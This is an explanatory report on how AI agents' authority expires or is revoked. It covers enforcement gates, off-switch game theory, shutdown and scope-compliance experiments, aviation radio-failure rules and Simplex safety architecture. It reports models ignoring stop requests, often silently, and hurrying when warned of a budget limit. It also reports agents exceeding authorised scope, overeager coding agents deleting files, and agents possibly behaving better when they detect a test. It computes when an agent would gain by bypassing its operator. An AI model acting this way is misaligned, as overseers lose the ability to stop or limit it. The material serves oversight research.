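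The list also covers the phase of the task. When the migration agent finishes copying records and starts deleting the old database, its software has not changed, but its mistakes become much harder to reverse. The operator could leave deletion off the list, so that the agent needs a new grant before it deletes anything.

Changes on the list leave the grant in force. Zhang and Zhang reject the stricter rule of ending the grant whenever any byte of the agent changes, because harmless updates would keep interrupting the work. Their paper is a formal model without experiments, and they do not measure how often their own rule would interrupt the work.

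Below the ceiling, an agent's authority can shrink at any time, as it does when a lease expires and the agent returns to a baseline. It can grow only on evidence, such as a record of passed tests. Evidence can never raise the ceiling, because an agent may be able to produce the evidence itself, for instance by writing tests that it is sure to pass.

Each action must also be valid under one lease alone, so an agent can't fill gaps in one lease with parts of another. Suppose an agent has one lease to read customer records and another to send messages outside the company. A command that sends the records outside needs both permissions, and neither lease contains both, so the gate refuses it.

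Zhang and Zhang prove that under these rules no change in the agent can extend its effects beyond what the user granted. An action's real effects fall within the effects that the gate checked, which fall within the agent's current authority, which in turn falls within the ceiling set by the user's grant. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through the gate, that the gate's description of the agent covers everything the agent can do, and that the agent cannot alter the gate.

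### The incentive to keep authority

An agent rewarded only for finishing a job gets nothing if it stops when its lease expires with 60% of the work done. Its expected reward is higher if it carries on or obtains a renewal by whatever means work. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that formalises this for an off button. Under the theorem, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it can influence whether someone presses it and prefers what it expects to happen if no one does.

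The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button, so it does not cover an agent that minds tampering. Thorstad also criticises the broader argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. An agent may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) describes conditions under which an agent would choose to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain how much a proposed action is worth to them. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

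Let U be the action's value to the human, and let being switched off be worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of E[U]. If the human knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the human stops the robot whenever U is negative. This is never less than the value of acting at once or switching off, and it is greater than both if U might be either positive or negative.

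Suppose there is a 70% chance that the company still wants the migration agent to finish the job, in which case finishing is worth 10, and a 30% chance that finishing would do harm, in which case it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, stopping is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent asks.

The result depends on the human making good decisions. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 13e, which is still better than acting if e is below 46%. But if the agent is 95% sure that the company wants the job finished, acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the agent does better to bypass an operator who gets one decision in ten wrong.

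Later papers relax other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and calls the original paper's probability distributions typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find that the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to many steps, and its agent's incentive to defer comes from rewards that the agent learns rather than from built-in uncertainty.

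The original game applies poorly to expiry. Its robot gains from waiting because it learns something about U from the human's decision, but it would learn nothing about U from a clock reaching 22:00. If the migration agent cannot reach anyone after its lease expires, it carries on, because acting is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. An agent with exactly the motives recommended in the game would therefore still need a gate.

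Orseau and Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility in 2016 for agents that learn from reward. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the proposals for removing an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for each delivery through a short corridor and 0.8 through a longer one, but an operator interrupts half its trips through the short corridor. If the robot averages the rewards from all its trips through each corridor, it values the short one at 0.5 and learns to take the longer one, where the operator can't interrupt it. If it leaves the interrupted trips out of the average, it values the short corridor at 1 and has no reason to avoid the operator.

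This method assumes that the learning process can recognise interruptions and set them aside. It addresses what an agent learns from past interruptions, but does not by itself deal with an agent that reads in its instructions that its authority ends at 22:00 and hurries or keeps working past that time to finish.

### Whether models stop when told

Biyani and colleagues tested how models respond to a request to stop in the middle of a task. They inserted a shutdown request into recordings of agents doing programming work and noted the model's next response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first have a controller check the digital signature on the request. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or recorded sessions, making 63,000 tests.

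With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. An earlier round left out the signature check and used one point per task and request. In another test, the team hid stop requests in files the agent read while working. An agent should ignore these, because anyone who can edit a file could have written them.

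| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check (Terminal-Bench 2) | Failed to stop, without it | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Some of the failures in the middle column may be sensible caution about a message that anyone could have sent. Fable 5 ignored many unsigned requests but always stopped on these tasks when it could check the signature. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped readily with or without a signature to check, so an outsider could easily have stopped it too.

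In the developer recordings, 60.8% of the failures came after the controller had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. Some models' stated reasons were that the task came first or was nearly finished. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6% early in the recording to 6.1% near the end. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it treated later requests as less suspicious.

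The request most like an expiring lease was a notice that the agent had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it may read and write) and must stop. Without the signature check, this request had the highest failure rate of the six, at 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench 2. In some responses, the agent treated it as a reason to work faster. An expiry warning could have the same effect on an agent trying to finish its task, so the operator should not assume that earlier notice makes it stop sooner.

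In the runs without the signature check, 77% of the failures were silent, meaning the agent continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

### Whether models stay within their scope

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to stated limits when doing so means failing the task. Eight models were given 30 computer-security tasks that an agent could finish only by going outside its authorised scope. Each model made 180 attempts with the limits stated. The share of attempts that stayed within scope ranged from 34.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.7% for Trinity Large Thinking, an open-weight model. Trinity was also one of the two models least able to complete the tasks when no limits applied.

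More capable models were not consistently worse at staying within scope. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 percentage points more of the unrestricted tasks than Sonnet 4.6, but stayed within scope in 70.0% of attempts, about twice Sonnet's rate. Writing the limits as a formal document rather than a casual message made no consistent difference.

In 227 of the 1,440 attempts, the agent handed in a result it could have obtained only by breaking the limits. Another language model judged the records and found 331 more violations. A human check suggested that the judge was too strict, and correcting for this raises the range to 38.1% to 95.6%. Caldwell and colleagues regard their violation rates as an upper bound for ordinary work, which can usually be finished within the limits.

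On ordinary tasks, telling an agent what it is authorised to do seems to help keep it within those limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often programming agents did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, depending on the model. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that appears to describe the same benchmark, reports a rise from 0.0% to 17.1% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

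Qu and colleagues interpret this as a problem with the tests. If the prompt spells out the limits, the agent can follow them without having to work them out from the task. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of how the agent behaves when a user writes only "triage these tickets". Similarly, an agent that stops when its prompt gives the exact deadline may not stop when it has to infer that its permission has ended.

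### What the failures mean

Thorstad argues that the shutdown experiments published before his paper give little support to fears of catastrophe. He points out that one leading study used a single task in which the models could do no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model. When a team at DeepMind told three models how to shut down, the resistance disappeared, so on this view many apparent refusals are misunderstandings.

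*ShutdownMod* addresses part of this criticism, since it used many tasks and let the agent confirm who had sent the request. It does not show why the models failed to stop, because it takes their reasons from what they wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour. On SWE-bench Verified, the models gave no reason in about half the failures. The test would also miss an agent that prevented its operator from sending the request.

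Models may also behave better when they detect a test. Two other models judged how likely the transcripts were to come from an evaluation, and gave the Terminal-Bench 2 transcripts an average score of 0.975. They gave the developer recordings 0.788, close to the 0.807 they gave transcripts from real use.

An agent's reason for ignoring an expiry matters a great deal for predicting what more capable systems will do, but less for deciding whether to install a gate today. If an agent's leases lapse 500 times a month and it ignores 1% of the lapses, it acts without authority about five times a month, whether it misunderstood the expiry or wanted to finish its task.

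### The limits of the gate

A gate checks an action only as the action passes through it, so an export that starts at 21:59 may run long after a 22:00 expiry. Long jobs therefore need further checks while they run. If the migration agent has to pass the gate before each batch of 10,000 records, it can move at most 10,000 after its lease expires, which takes about six seconds. But if the gate refuses every action after expiry, the agent cannot release its lock on the database, so the operator has to permit such emergency actions in advance.

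The gate can also fail if its copy of the grants is out of date, because it will then enforce permissions that no longer exist. Choi and colleagues did not test this case.

Some actions may never reach the gate, or may do more than the gate can detect. Zhang and Zhang describe an agent that gains a network connection without the gate being notified. An action the gate still classes as local can then send data outside. The gate applies its rules correctly to outdated information about the agent, and nothing limits how often this can happen. Several permitted changes can also combine to open a route that none would open alone. Zhang and Zhang regard this as the main unsolved problem in their model.

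A gate cannot remove information that an agent has already read. An agent may read confidential records under one lease, keep them in memory after that lease expires, and later include them in a message that another lease allows it to send. The gate allows both the reading and the sending because each is valid under its own lease. To prevent the disclosure, the operator can use labels that stay with the data and restrict where it can go. The operator can also erase the agent's working memory when the first lease ends, although this removes what the agent would need to resume the job.

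## Continuing on the last valid instruction

A system can continue acting on an expired authorisation without contacting anyone. A system with no designed fallback does this by default, because nothing stops it. An enforcement gate would normally block further action, so the authoriser has to agree beforehand that permission will continue after the deadline or the loss of contact. Aviation has had such an agreement since 1948 for aircraft whose radios fail.

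### Radio failure in cloud

Under instrument flight rules (IFR), pilots can fly through cloud using their instruments while air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. A controller gives each flight a clearance, which authorizes it to follow a stated route and altitude as far as a point called the clearance limit. A pilot whose radio fails cannot receive the next clearance.

The United States rule for radio failure is 14 CFR 91.185, listed under *IFR operations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. If the weather allows the pilot to fly by sight, the pilot must do so and land as soon as practicable. *Section 4. Two-way Radio Communications Failure* (2015), from the pilot manual of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that an aircraft without radio contact may force controllers to reroute or delay other flights. It adds that "practicable" does not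 mean "possible", so the pilot need not land at an unsuitable airport or a few minutes short of the destination.

In cloud, the pilot carries on. The rule gives the route in order of preference:

1. Follow the route in the last clearance.
2. If the controller was steering the aircraft by giving it headings, fly straight to the point or route that the controller named.
3. Without an assigned route, follow the one that the controller said to expect.
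4. Without either, follow the route in the flight plan.

For each part of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for instrument flight, and the one the controller said to expect. In an example from the 2015 manual, an aircraft is flying from A to E. The controller has assigned 6,000 feet and told the pilot to expect 8,000 feet at B, and the radio fails before the aircraft reaches B.

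| Part of the route | Last assigned (feet) | Told to expect (feet) | Minimum (feet) | Altitude flown (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 6,000 | not yet in effect | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| B to C | 6,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| C to D | 6,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| D to E | 6,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

Minimum altitudes keep aircraft clear of high ground. Between C and D, a pilot who stayed at the last assigned altitude would be 5,000 feet below the minimum, so the rule overrides the instruction.

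The rule also covers the clearance limit, the point where the pilot's clearance ends. Suppose this point is along the route, and a controller tells the pilot to circle there and expect further clearance at 15:20. If the radio then fails, the pilot leaves at 15:20 without the clearance, flies to a point where an approach to the airport begins, and starts down as close as possible to the estimated arrival time. If the controller gave no time, the pilot leaves the clearance limit on reaching it and then follows the same steps to land.

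### How controllers use the rule

The current edition of the FAA's *Section 4. Two-way Radio Communications Failure* tells pilots that controllers will assume the pilot is following 91.185. The FAA's *Section 4. Control Actions* (2014), from an earlier edition of its order for controllers, likewise bases control on "anticipated pilot actions". The pilot sets the transponder, a device that replies to radar, to code 7600 to show that the radio has failed. Pilot and controller can then each work out the aircraft's path from what they already know, and the controller can move other traffic out of the way.

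The international version works the same way. *Communication Failure Policy Review* (2025), from the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations (IFATCA), traces it to the first edition of the rules of the air from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. Today, an aircraft in cloud and outside radar coverage generally keeps its last assigned speed and level for 20 minutes after it misses a compulsory position report, then adjusts both to match its flight plan. An airliner at 800 km/h covers about 270 km in that time.

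IFATCA argues that some delay of this kind is vital because neither the crew nor the controller is likely to notice the failure immediately. In a large area of airspace, a controller may not notice for many minutes. If the crew changed course as soon as they noticed, the controller could be clearing traffic from the wrong path.

Staying predictable puts a burden on the crew, who may have to fly for hours without contact and cross borders on the way. Some countries have sent fighter jets to intercept airliners that were out of contact. Pilots' representatives want the option of turning back or diverting, and ICAO is considering it. IFATCA expects that controllers would then keep a larger area clear until they knew what the crew intended, so more of the burden would fall on other flights.

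The rule works less well when the failure is on the ground. In AOPA's *The problem with lost com procedures*, the airline pilot Chip Wright describes the radar and radio outages at Newark in 2025, which led to several dozen diversions. He points out that the FAA wrote its procedure for a single aircraft with a broken radio. If a whole control facility loses contact, several aircraft may be due at the same point at once, each correctly following its last instruction, and no controller can move them apart. The procedure also does not specify how long a loss of contact must last before it counts as a failure. A fleet of drones controlled from one base would have the same problem if the base failed.

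### Lost-link plans for uncrewed aircraft

The FAA accepts that no rule can cover every radio failure and expects pilots to use their judgement when the rules fall short. An uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link has no pilot who can do this, so its operator has to program its response before take-off.

According to *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems* of the FAA's order for controllers, operators program lost-link procedures into the aircraft's flight management system along with the flight plan. The aircraft may transmit code 7400 to signal a lost link. The controller then looks up the procedure in the aircraft's certificate and makes the arrangements the procedure requires. If the aircraft departs from the procedure, the controller follows the order's chapter on emergencies.

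The FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* requires the operator's certificate of authorisation to include the procedure, and controllers must have access to it in its simplest form. A note in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, a controllers' reference page, lists the minimum contents:

- the route and altitudes that the aircraft will fly
- the points where it will circle
- the communications procedures
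- the places where the operator will end the flight if recovery is not feasible

A lost-link plan may therefore send the aircraft home instead of letting it finish its task. As with the radio-failure rule, controllers know in advance what the aircraft will do.

Controllers also need time to act on the plan. In 2019, FAA researchers suggested giving controllers the lost-link information within 2 minutes and having the aircraft fly straight for at least 4 minutes after they receive the route. If the information takes the full 2 minutes, an aircraft at 400 km/h would fly straight for at least 40 km after losing its link.

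ICAO's standards for the command and control (C2) link are due to apply from 26 November 2026. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025), a draft that carries them directly into Fijian rules, uses a "lost C2 Link decision time" to separate an interruption from a lost link. This is the longest an aircraft's link can be too poor for safe control before it counts as lost. The definition gives no figure because the right period depends on the airspace and the operation.

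Other parts of the international framework will take longer. A companion set of standards for operators was due to apply on the same day, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. *Report of the IFATCA Representative* (Diotalevi, 2026) says that ICAO's technical commission has recommended postponing these standards to November 2030. It also says that an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link can be difficult to intercept, because its collision-avoidance system stays on and may steer it away from the fighter sent to meet it.

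An aircraft may fail to carry out its lost-link plan. On 2 August 2010, a United States Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight from a naval airfield in Maryland. It should have followed its programmed return procedure but flew about 23 miles north-northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators regained control through another ground station and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault.

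The Fire Scout kept flying, but it was not following any instruction its operators had intended to apply. A controller who relied on the written procedure would therefore have cleared the wrong airspace. Operators can reduce this risk by deliberately cutting the control link on test flights over empty ground, which runs the same software before anyone has to depend on it.

### A simulated mission without its controller

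*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) tests whether a drone mission can continue after the program commanding it disappears. The researchers built a server that passes commands from a client program, which may be running a language model, to the drone's autopilot. The server itself records the mission's progress. A simulated mission lasting 37.8 minutes survived a 4-minute absence of the client. In a separate flight, the researchers destroyed the client in the middle of a survey and the aircraft kept flying.

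These flights show that the mechanism can work, but they are weak evidence that it is reliable, because a system that failed on half of all flights would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. The client in the 37.8-minute mission was also a fixed script, with no language model making decisions. No grant expired during the gap, and the drone was carrying out orders that everyone still wanted, so the test does not show whether it should continue after its authority has lapsed.

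When a language model supervised the same mission, six of the nine scored trials failed. With so few trials, the result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 30% and 93%. It still suggests that staying connected to a supervising model can be worse than going without a supervisor for a few minutes.

Ramos Silva and Burke trace failures in the study's multi-step missions partly to their own design. The starting point, the list of legs and the test for completion existed only in the text the model was working from. The server tracked single legs, but its reports seemed to describe the whole mission, and the models acted on them. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that holds the mission's state should also report its status. Similarly, a drone that has to continue alone needs the whole instruction on board before the link fails, including the condition that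 ends it.

### Instructions that have gone stale

An instruction reflects what the authoriser knew when giving it. An engineer might send a drone to photograph a crack in a bridge to help decide whether lorries may cross. If a colleague on the bridge settles the question five minutes later, the photographs are no longer needed. If a crane goes up beside the bridge, the route that was safe at take-off may now be dangerous. In both cases, the drone can follow its instruction perfectly and still do something nobody wants.

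A system checks its permission at one moment and uses it later, and security engineers call the time in between the gap between check and use. The gap lasts seconds when an operating system pauses a program, but it can last months when an agent runs on a schedule.

Suppose the facts behind an approval change at random, on average once every m days. The chance that they have changed after t days is then 1 − e^(−t/m). With m = 30, that chance is about 0.02% after ten minutes, 3% after a day and 86% after 60 days. An agent that acts within ten minutes of approval can usually rely on it, but an agent that runs every night on a two-month-old approval is usually acting on outdated facts.

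Under the radio-failure rule, pilots ignore an expected altitude that is out of date. If the controller told the pilot to expect 8,000 feet at B and the radio fails after the aircraft has passed B without that clearance, the pilot ignores that altitude because the controller had the chance to assign it and did not. Designers can treat other instructions the same way by giving each assumption an expiry time separate from the grant's.

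For software agents, Surapani and colleagues recommend deciding authorisation each time the agent calls a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. This shortens the gap between check and use to the length of one call. But a check detects a change only if someone has recorded it. If the bridge engineer never cancels the request for photographs, every check will show that the drone still has permission.

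### Instructions without an end

An aviation clearance leads to a landing, but many instructions, such as "monitor this inbox" or "relay this signal", have no natural end. A system that can no longer receive commands can keep following such an instruction for as long as it has power.

Galaxy 15, a communications satellite owned by Intelsat, stopped accepting commands in April 2010 but kept transmitting at full power. It drifted east along the orbit it shared with other communications satellites. Some of these used the same frequencies, so their operators had to work with Intelsat to avoid interference. In late December the satellite's battery ran down, its command equipment reset, and Intelsat regained control.

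The cause was a technical fault, but the satellite also acted without authority, because its owner wanted to switch off the transmitter and could not. The last valid instruction stayed in force for more than eight months, and ended only because the battery ran out. A command-loss timer set to switch off the transmitter after seven days would have cut this to a week, as long as it did not depend on the equipment that had failed. Such a timer would also interrupt service unnecessarily whenever a fault on the ground lasted more than seven days.

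A short grant of authority does not solve this problem if the fallback is to continue. If the bridge-inspection drone has a ten-minute lease but carries on as before when it expires, the lease does not limit how long the drone operates. The instruction needs its own stopping point, such as a number of photographs or a time by which the drone must land.

### Silence meant as a stop

If a holder continues after its lease expires, the authoriser can no longer stop it by declining to renew. For example, the authoriser may wait for a drone's lease on some airspace to run out, give that airspace to a second drone and find the first one still there.

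Controllers avoid this problem with a silent airliner because they never use silence to order it to stop. To change its instructions, they try to reach it. Under the 2014 FAA order, they try emergency frequencies and broadcast over radio navigation beacons. A pilot who can hear but not transmit can acknowledge by changing the transponder setting or making a turn. If contact has not resumed after five minutes, controllers treat the flight as suspicious and report it.

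An authoriser has to choose one meaning for silence and build the system around it. Silence means "continue" for network equipment that keeps its last known settings when it can't reach its controller. A system designed this way needs another way to receive a stop command, and the authoriser must assume that it is still active until there is evidence that it has stopped. If silence means "stop", the system must not continue on its last instruction, however harmless the task seems.

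### Authority that outlives its task

Software agents often keep their authority after a task ends because nobody revokes it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents in digital and physical settings, calls it authority persistence when an agent retains credentials or permission to act after the original interaction. The review distinguishes this from remembering a conversation or resuming a paused task, neither of which gives an agent legitimate recurring permission. It also finds that public evidence is much stronger for agents' ability to finish bounded tasks than for their ability to manage obligations over weeks or months.

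Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to email a report to five people every Monday, and one of them leaves to join a competitor. The agent still has the password, the mailing list and the instruction, so it sends her the report the following Monday. Because there was no technical error, an operator who looks only for failed jobs will not notice the mistake.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state between sessions, suggests that researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Of the 435 works it covers, 72 deal with authority. These include ways to grant and check permission, but almost none to revoke it dynamically, let it expire, or confirm afterwards that an action was authorised when it was taken. Usually, no mechanism detects that the consent behind a permission has lapsed. Agents that start afresh for each task avoid the problem only because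 their permissions reset between tasks.

One remedy is to restore that reset by ending permission with the task. *Always-On Agents* describes a design that turns the user's stated intent into a policy for one session. The policy can narrow what the agent's credentials allow but can never widen it. In the weekly-report example, an operator could apply the same idea in four steps:

1. Create a credential for this Monday's report that allows one message to each address on the list.
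2. Compare the list with the current staff directory before releasing the credential to the gate.
3. Cancel the credential when the mail server confirms that it has sent the messages.
4. Cancel it at noon in any case, in case the confirmation never arrives.

The third step relies on the mail server because an agent may wrongly report that it has finished. If the agent decided when its task was over, it could also keep its permission by never declaring the task complete. The time limit in the fourth step covers both problems.

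If permission ends with each task, someone or something has to grant it again next time. A person who approves every run may soon stop reading the requests. In this example, software can check the list against the staff directory each time and involve the manager only when the two no longer match.

### Finishing the record migration

The agent moving customer records still has 800,000 of 2 million left to move when its grant expires, and it would need 8 minutes to finish. The company can't take orders until the move is complete. Suppose an operator would need an hour to renew the grant, and the agent would keep the database locked while it waited.

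If the grant merely timed out, continuing gives the company what it wanted, and orders resume after 8 minutes instead of 68. The agent has acted without permission unless the grant allowed for this, but the operator would probably have renewed the grant.

Now suppose the owner withdrew the grant after finding a fault in the mapping, the set of rules that converts old records into the new format. The fault puts the wrong delivery address on 2% of records. When the grant ends, 24,000 records are already wrong, and finishing the conversion would add another 16,000.

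| | The grant timed out | The owner found a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes | Orders resume after 8 minutes with correct records. | Orders resume after 8 minutes, and 40,000 customers have the wrong address. |
| The agent stops and waits | Orders resume after 68 minutes with correct records. | Orders stay blocked while staff correct the mapping and repair 24,000 records. |

If the agent can't tell which of these has happened, the better choice depends on the probability p of a fault. Let B be the benefit of finishing when the records are correct and D the extra damage when they are not. Finishing is better on average if (1 − p)B > pD, or equivalently if p < B/(B + D).

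Suppose each minute without orders costs £50, so finishing an hour earlier saves £3,000. If each additional wrong address costs £5 in lost parcels and staff time, the extra damage is £80,000. Finishing is better only if the chance of a fault is below 3.6%. The chance may be that low after an ordinary expiry, but this is very unlikely after a revocation.

The answer changes if the company can easily undo the move because it has kept the old database intact and can delete the new one. Each additional wrong record might then cost only 5p, which reduces the damage to £800 and makes finishing better as long as the chance of a fault is below 79%. The move stays easy to undo only until the new database takes its first order, because deleting it would then lose real sales. Checking a sample of the new records before releasing the lock would therefore help.

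The company should make this calculation when it writes the grant, since an agent biased towards finishing could choose a low value for p. The grant could let the agent complete the move after an expiry but require it to stop after a revocation, and the enforcement gate would need to apply the same rule. If the owner's revocation never arrived and the grant then expired, the agent could still complete the move by mistake, because it would detect only the expiry.

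## Continuing within a bounded operational envelope

An operational envelope lets a system do some further work after its authority lapses, but not finish the task. The bridge-inspection drone, for example, might be allowed to keep taking photographs for four minutes and then fly home.

### Setting the limits

An authoriser can limit the place, the time, the kind of action, the resources and how far anyone could reverse the results. The drone and the agent that is moving customer records might have these limits:

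| Limit | Bridge-inspection drone | Record-migration agent |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Within 60 m of the bridge, or on the route home | The customer table in the new database |
| Time | On the ground within 6 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Kind of action | Take photographs, hover, fly home and land | Write records from the current batch |
| Resources | At least 20% of battery left on landing | 10,000 records |
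| Reversibility | No fixing of sensors to the bridge | No deletion from the old database |

The limits affect each other. The drone is an 80-second flight from its base, and if landing takes 40 seconds, it has to leave the bridge within 4 minutes to be on the ground within 6. Its battery is at 35% and drains by 2.5 percentage points a minute, so if it lands at 6 minutes, it will have exactly 20% left. If a headwind slows the trip home, it has to leave earlier.

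The envelope needs a separate limit on reversibility because even a small action can be hard to undo. An operator can delete an unwanted photograph in a second, but removing an unwanted sensor from a bridge pier may need a crew and a boat.

The drone's envelope is what its operator permits on one flight. It is separate from the conditions the drone was designed to handle, which engineers of automated vehicles call the operational design domain. A manufacturer may have built the drone to fly at up to 120 m in winds of up to 12 m/s, and those limits are the same for every customer. The envelope may be much smaller, and the drone has to stay within both. If the wind rises to 15 m/s, the drone is outside its design conditions even if it is still 40 m from the bridge with three minutes left.

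### Authorising the envelope in advance

The authoriser has to approve the envelope before the drone's grant expires, because afterwards there may be nobody to ask. If the drone chose its own limits after that, it would be giving itself permission. An enforcement gate also needs a copy of the limits.

Armed forces have the same problem when they expect to lose contact with their weapons. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security website, argues that the important human judgement is the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. It notes that the United States military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. On this view, an operator who can't supervise a weapon in flight can still decide beforehand where, when and against what it may act.

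An authoriser who approves an envelope in advance also knows how long to wait. If the drone has a ten-minute lease and a six-minute envelope, it may be in the air for 16 minutes, and the authoriser should keep the airspace clear for that long.

As with the record migration, the grant can set different limits for different kinds of lapse. An operator might allow four more minutes of photography after an expiry or a lost link, but only the flight home after a revocation. Because a revocation may never reach the system, even the more generous limits should be acceptable to the operator after a revocation.

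### The Simplex architecture

A system can approach the edge of its envelope too fast to stop before crossing it. Control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture. Simplex is a form of run-time assurance, a family of methods that check a system's behaviour while it operates instead of relying only on tests done beforehand.

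*S3A* (2012), a security design based on Simplex, sums up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". Simplex has three parts:

- The main controller does the work. It performs well but may be too complicated for anyone to prove safe, as a neural network often is.
- The backup controller does much less, but it is simple enough for engineers to test and verify thoroughly.
- The decision module is a switch that normally passes on the main controller's commands and hands control to the backup when those commands become dangerous.

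Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, has a particularly simple backup. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses the same three parts on a drone. Both controllers continuously receive sensor data and compute their own commands, so the backup can take over at any time.

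Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint and operational limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system in admissible states from then on. A drone flying at full speed towards its boundary, with one metre left, is in an admissible but unrecoverable state because no controller can stop it in time.

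Let R be the set of recoverable states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a test that the decision module can apply at each control interval, which may be a fraction of a second:

1. Take the current state and the main controller's latest command.
2. Predict the state after one more interval under that command, assuming the worst case.
3. If the predicted state is in R, and the system stays admissible on the way, pass the command on.
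4. Otherwise, give control to the backup now.

If the system starts in R, it can never leave. Either the main controller's command keeps it in R, or the backup takes over from a state in R, where it can by definition keep the system safe. This holds regardless of why the main controller behaves as it does, whether because of a programming error, a hostile instruction or a strong preference for finishing the task.

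The guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module execute correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out. Both also need accurate measurements. If the measured position is wrong, the decision module may classify a drone as inside its boundary when it is already outside.

Simplex by itself keeps a system safe but doesn't keep it within its authority. To enforce an envelope, engineers can treat every state outside the authorised limits as inadmissible, even a safe one. The state can also include time. The drone at the bridge needs 2 minutes to fly home and land, so once less than 2 minutes of its envelope remain, its state is no longer recoverable. The decision module has to send it home before then. Limits on the kind of action, such as a ban on deleting records, are better suited to an enforcement gate, because they depend on the command rather than on where the system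 will be a moment later.

### Stopping before a geofence

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a drone must not cross. Suppose a drone is flying straight at its geofence at 10 m/s. It takes 0.5 seconds to react to a brake command, then slows by 4 m/s every second.

- During the delay, it travels 10 × 0.5 = 5 m.
- While braking, it travels 10² ÷ (2 × 4) = 12.5 m.
- It must therefore receive the order at least 17.5 m before the boundary.

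In general, a drone moving towards the boundary at speed v, with delay t and braking rate a, needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. The recoverable states are those in which the drone is at least this far from the boundary. The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a faster drone needs much more room.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
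| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | 5.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 28.1 m | 35.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m |

In a permitted zone 50 m across, there would be nowhere that the drone could safely fly at 20 m/s.

Turning away takes more room than braking. If the drone keeps its speed and turns with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², it follows a circle with a radius of 10² ÷ 4 = 25 m. With the delay, it has to start turning 30 m from the boundary. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so it has to turn.

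The decision module needs a slightly larger margin than 17.5 m because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates towards the boundary at 4 m/s² until the next check. The drone is then about 1 m closer and flying at 10.4 m/s, and it needs 18.7 m to stop, so the module has to switch at 19.7 m. If the drone's satellite positioning can be wrong by 3 m, the module has to switch at 22.7 m.

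### Working out which states are recoverable

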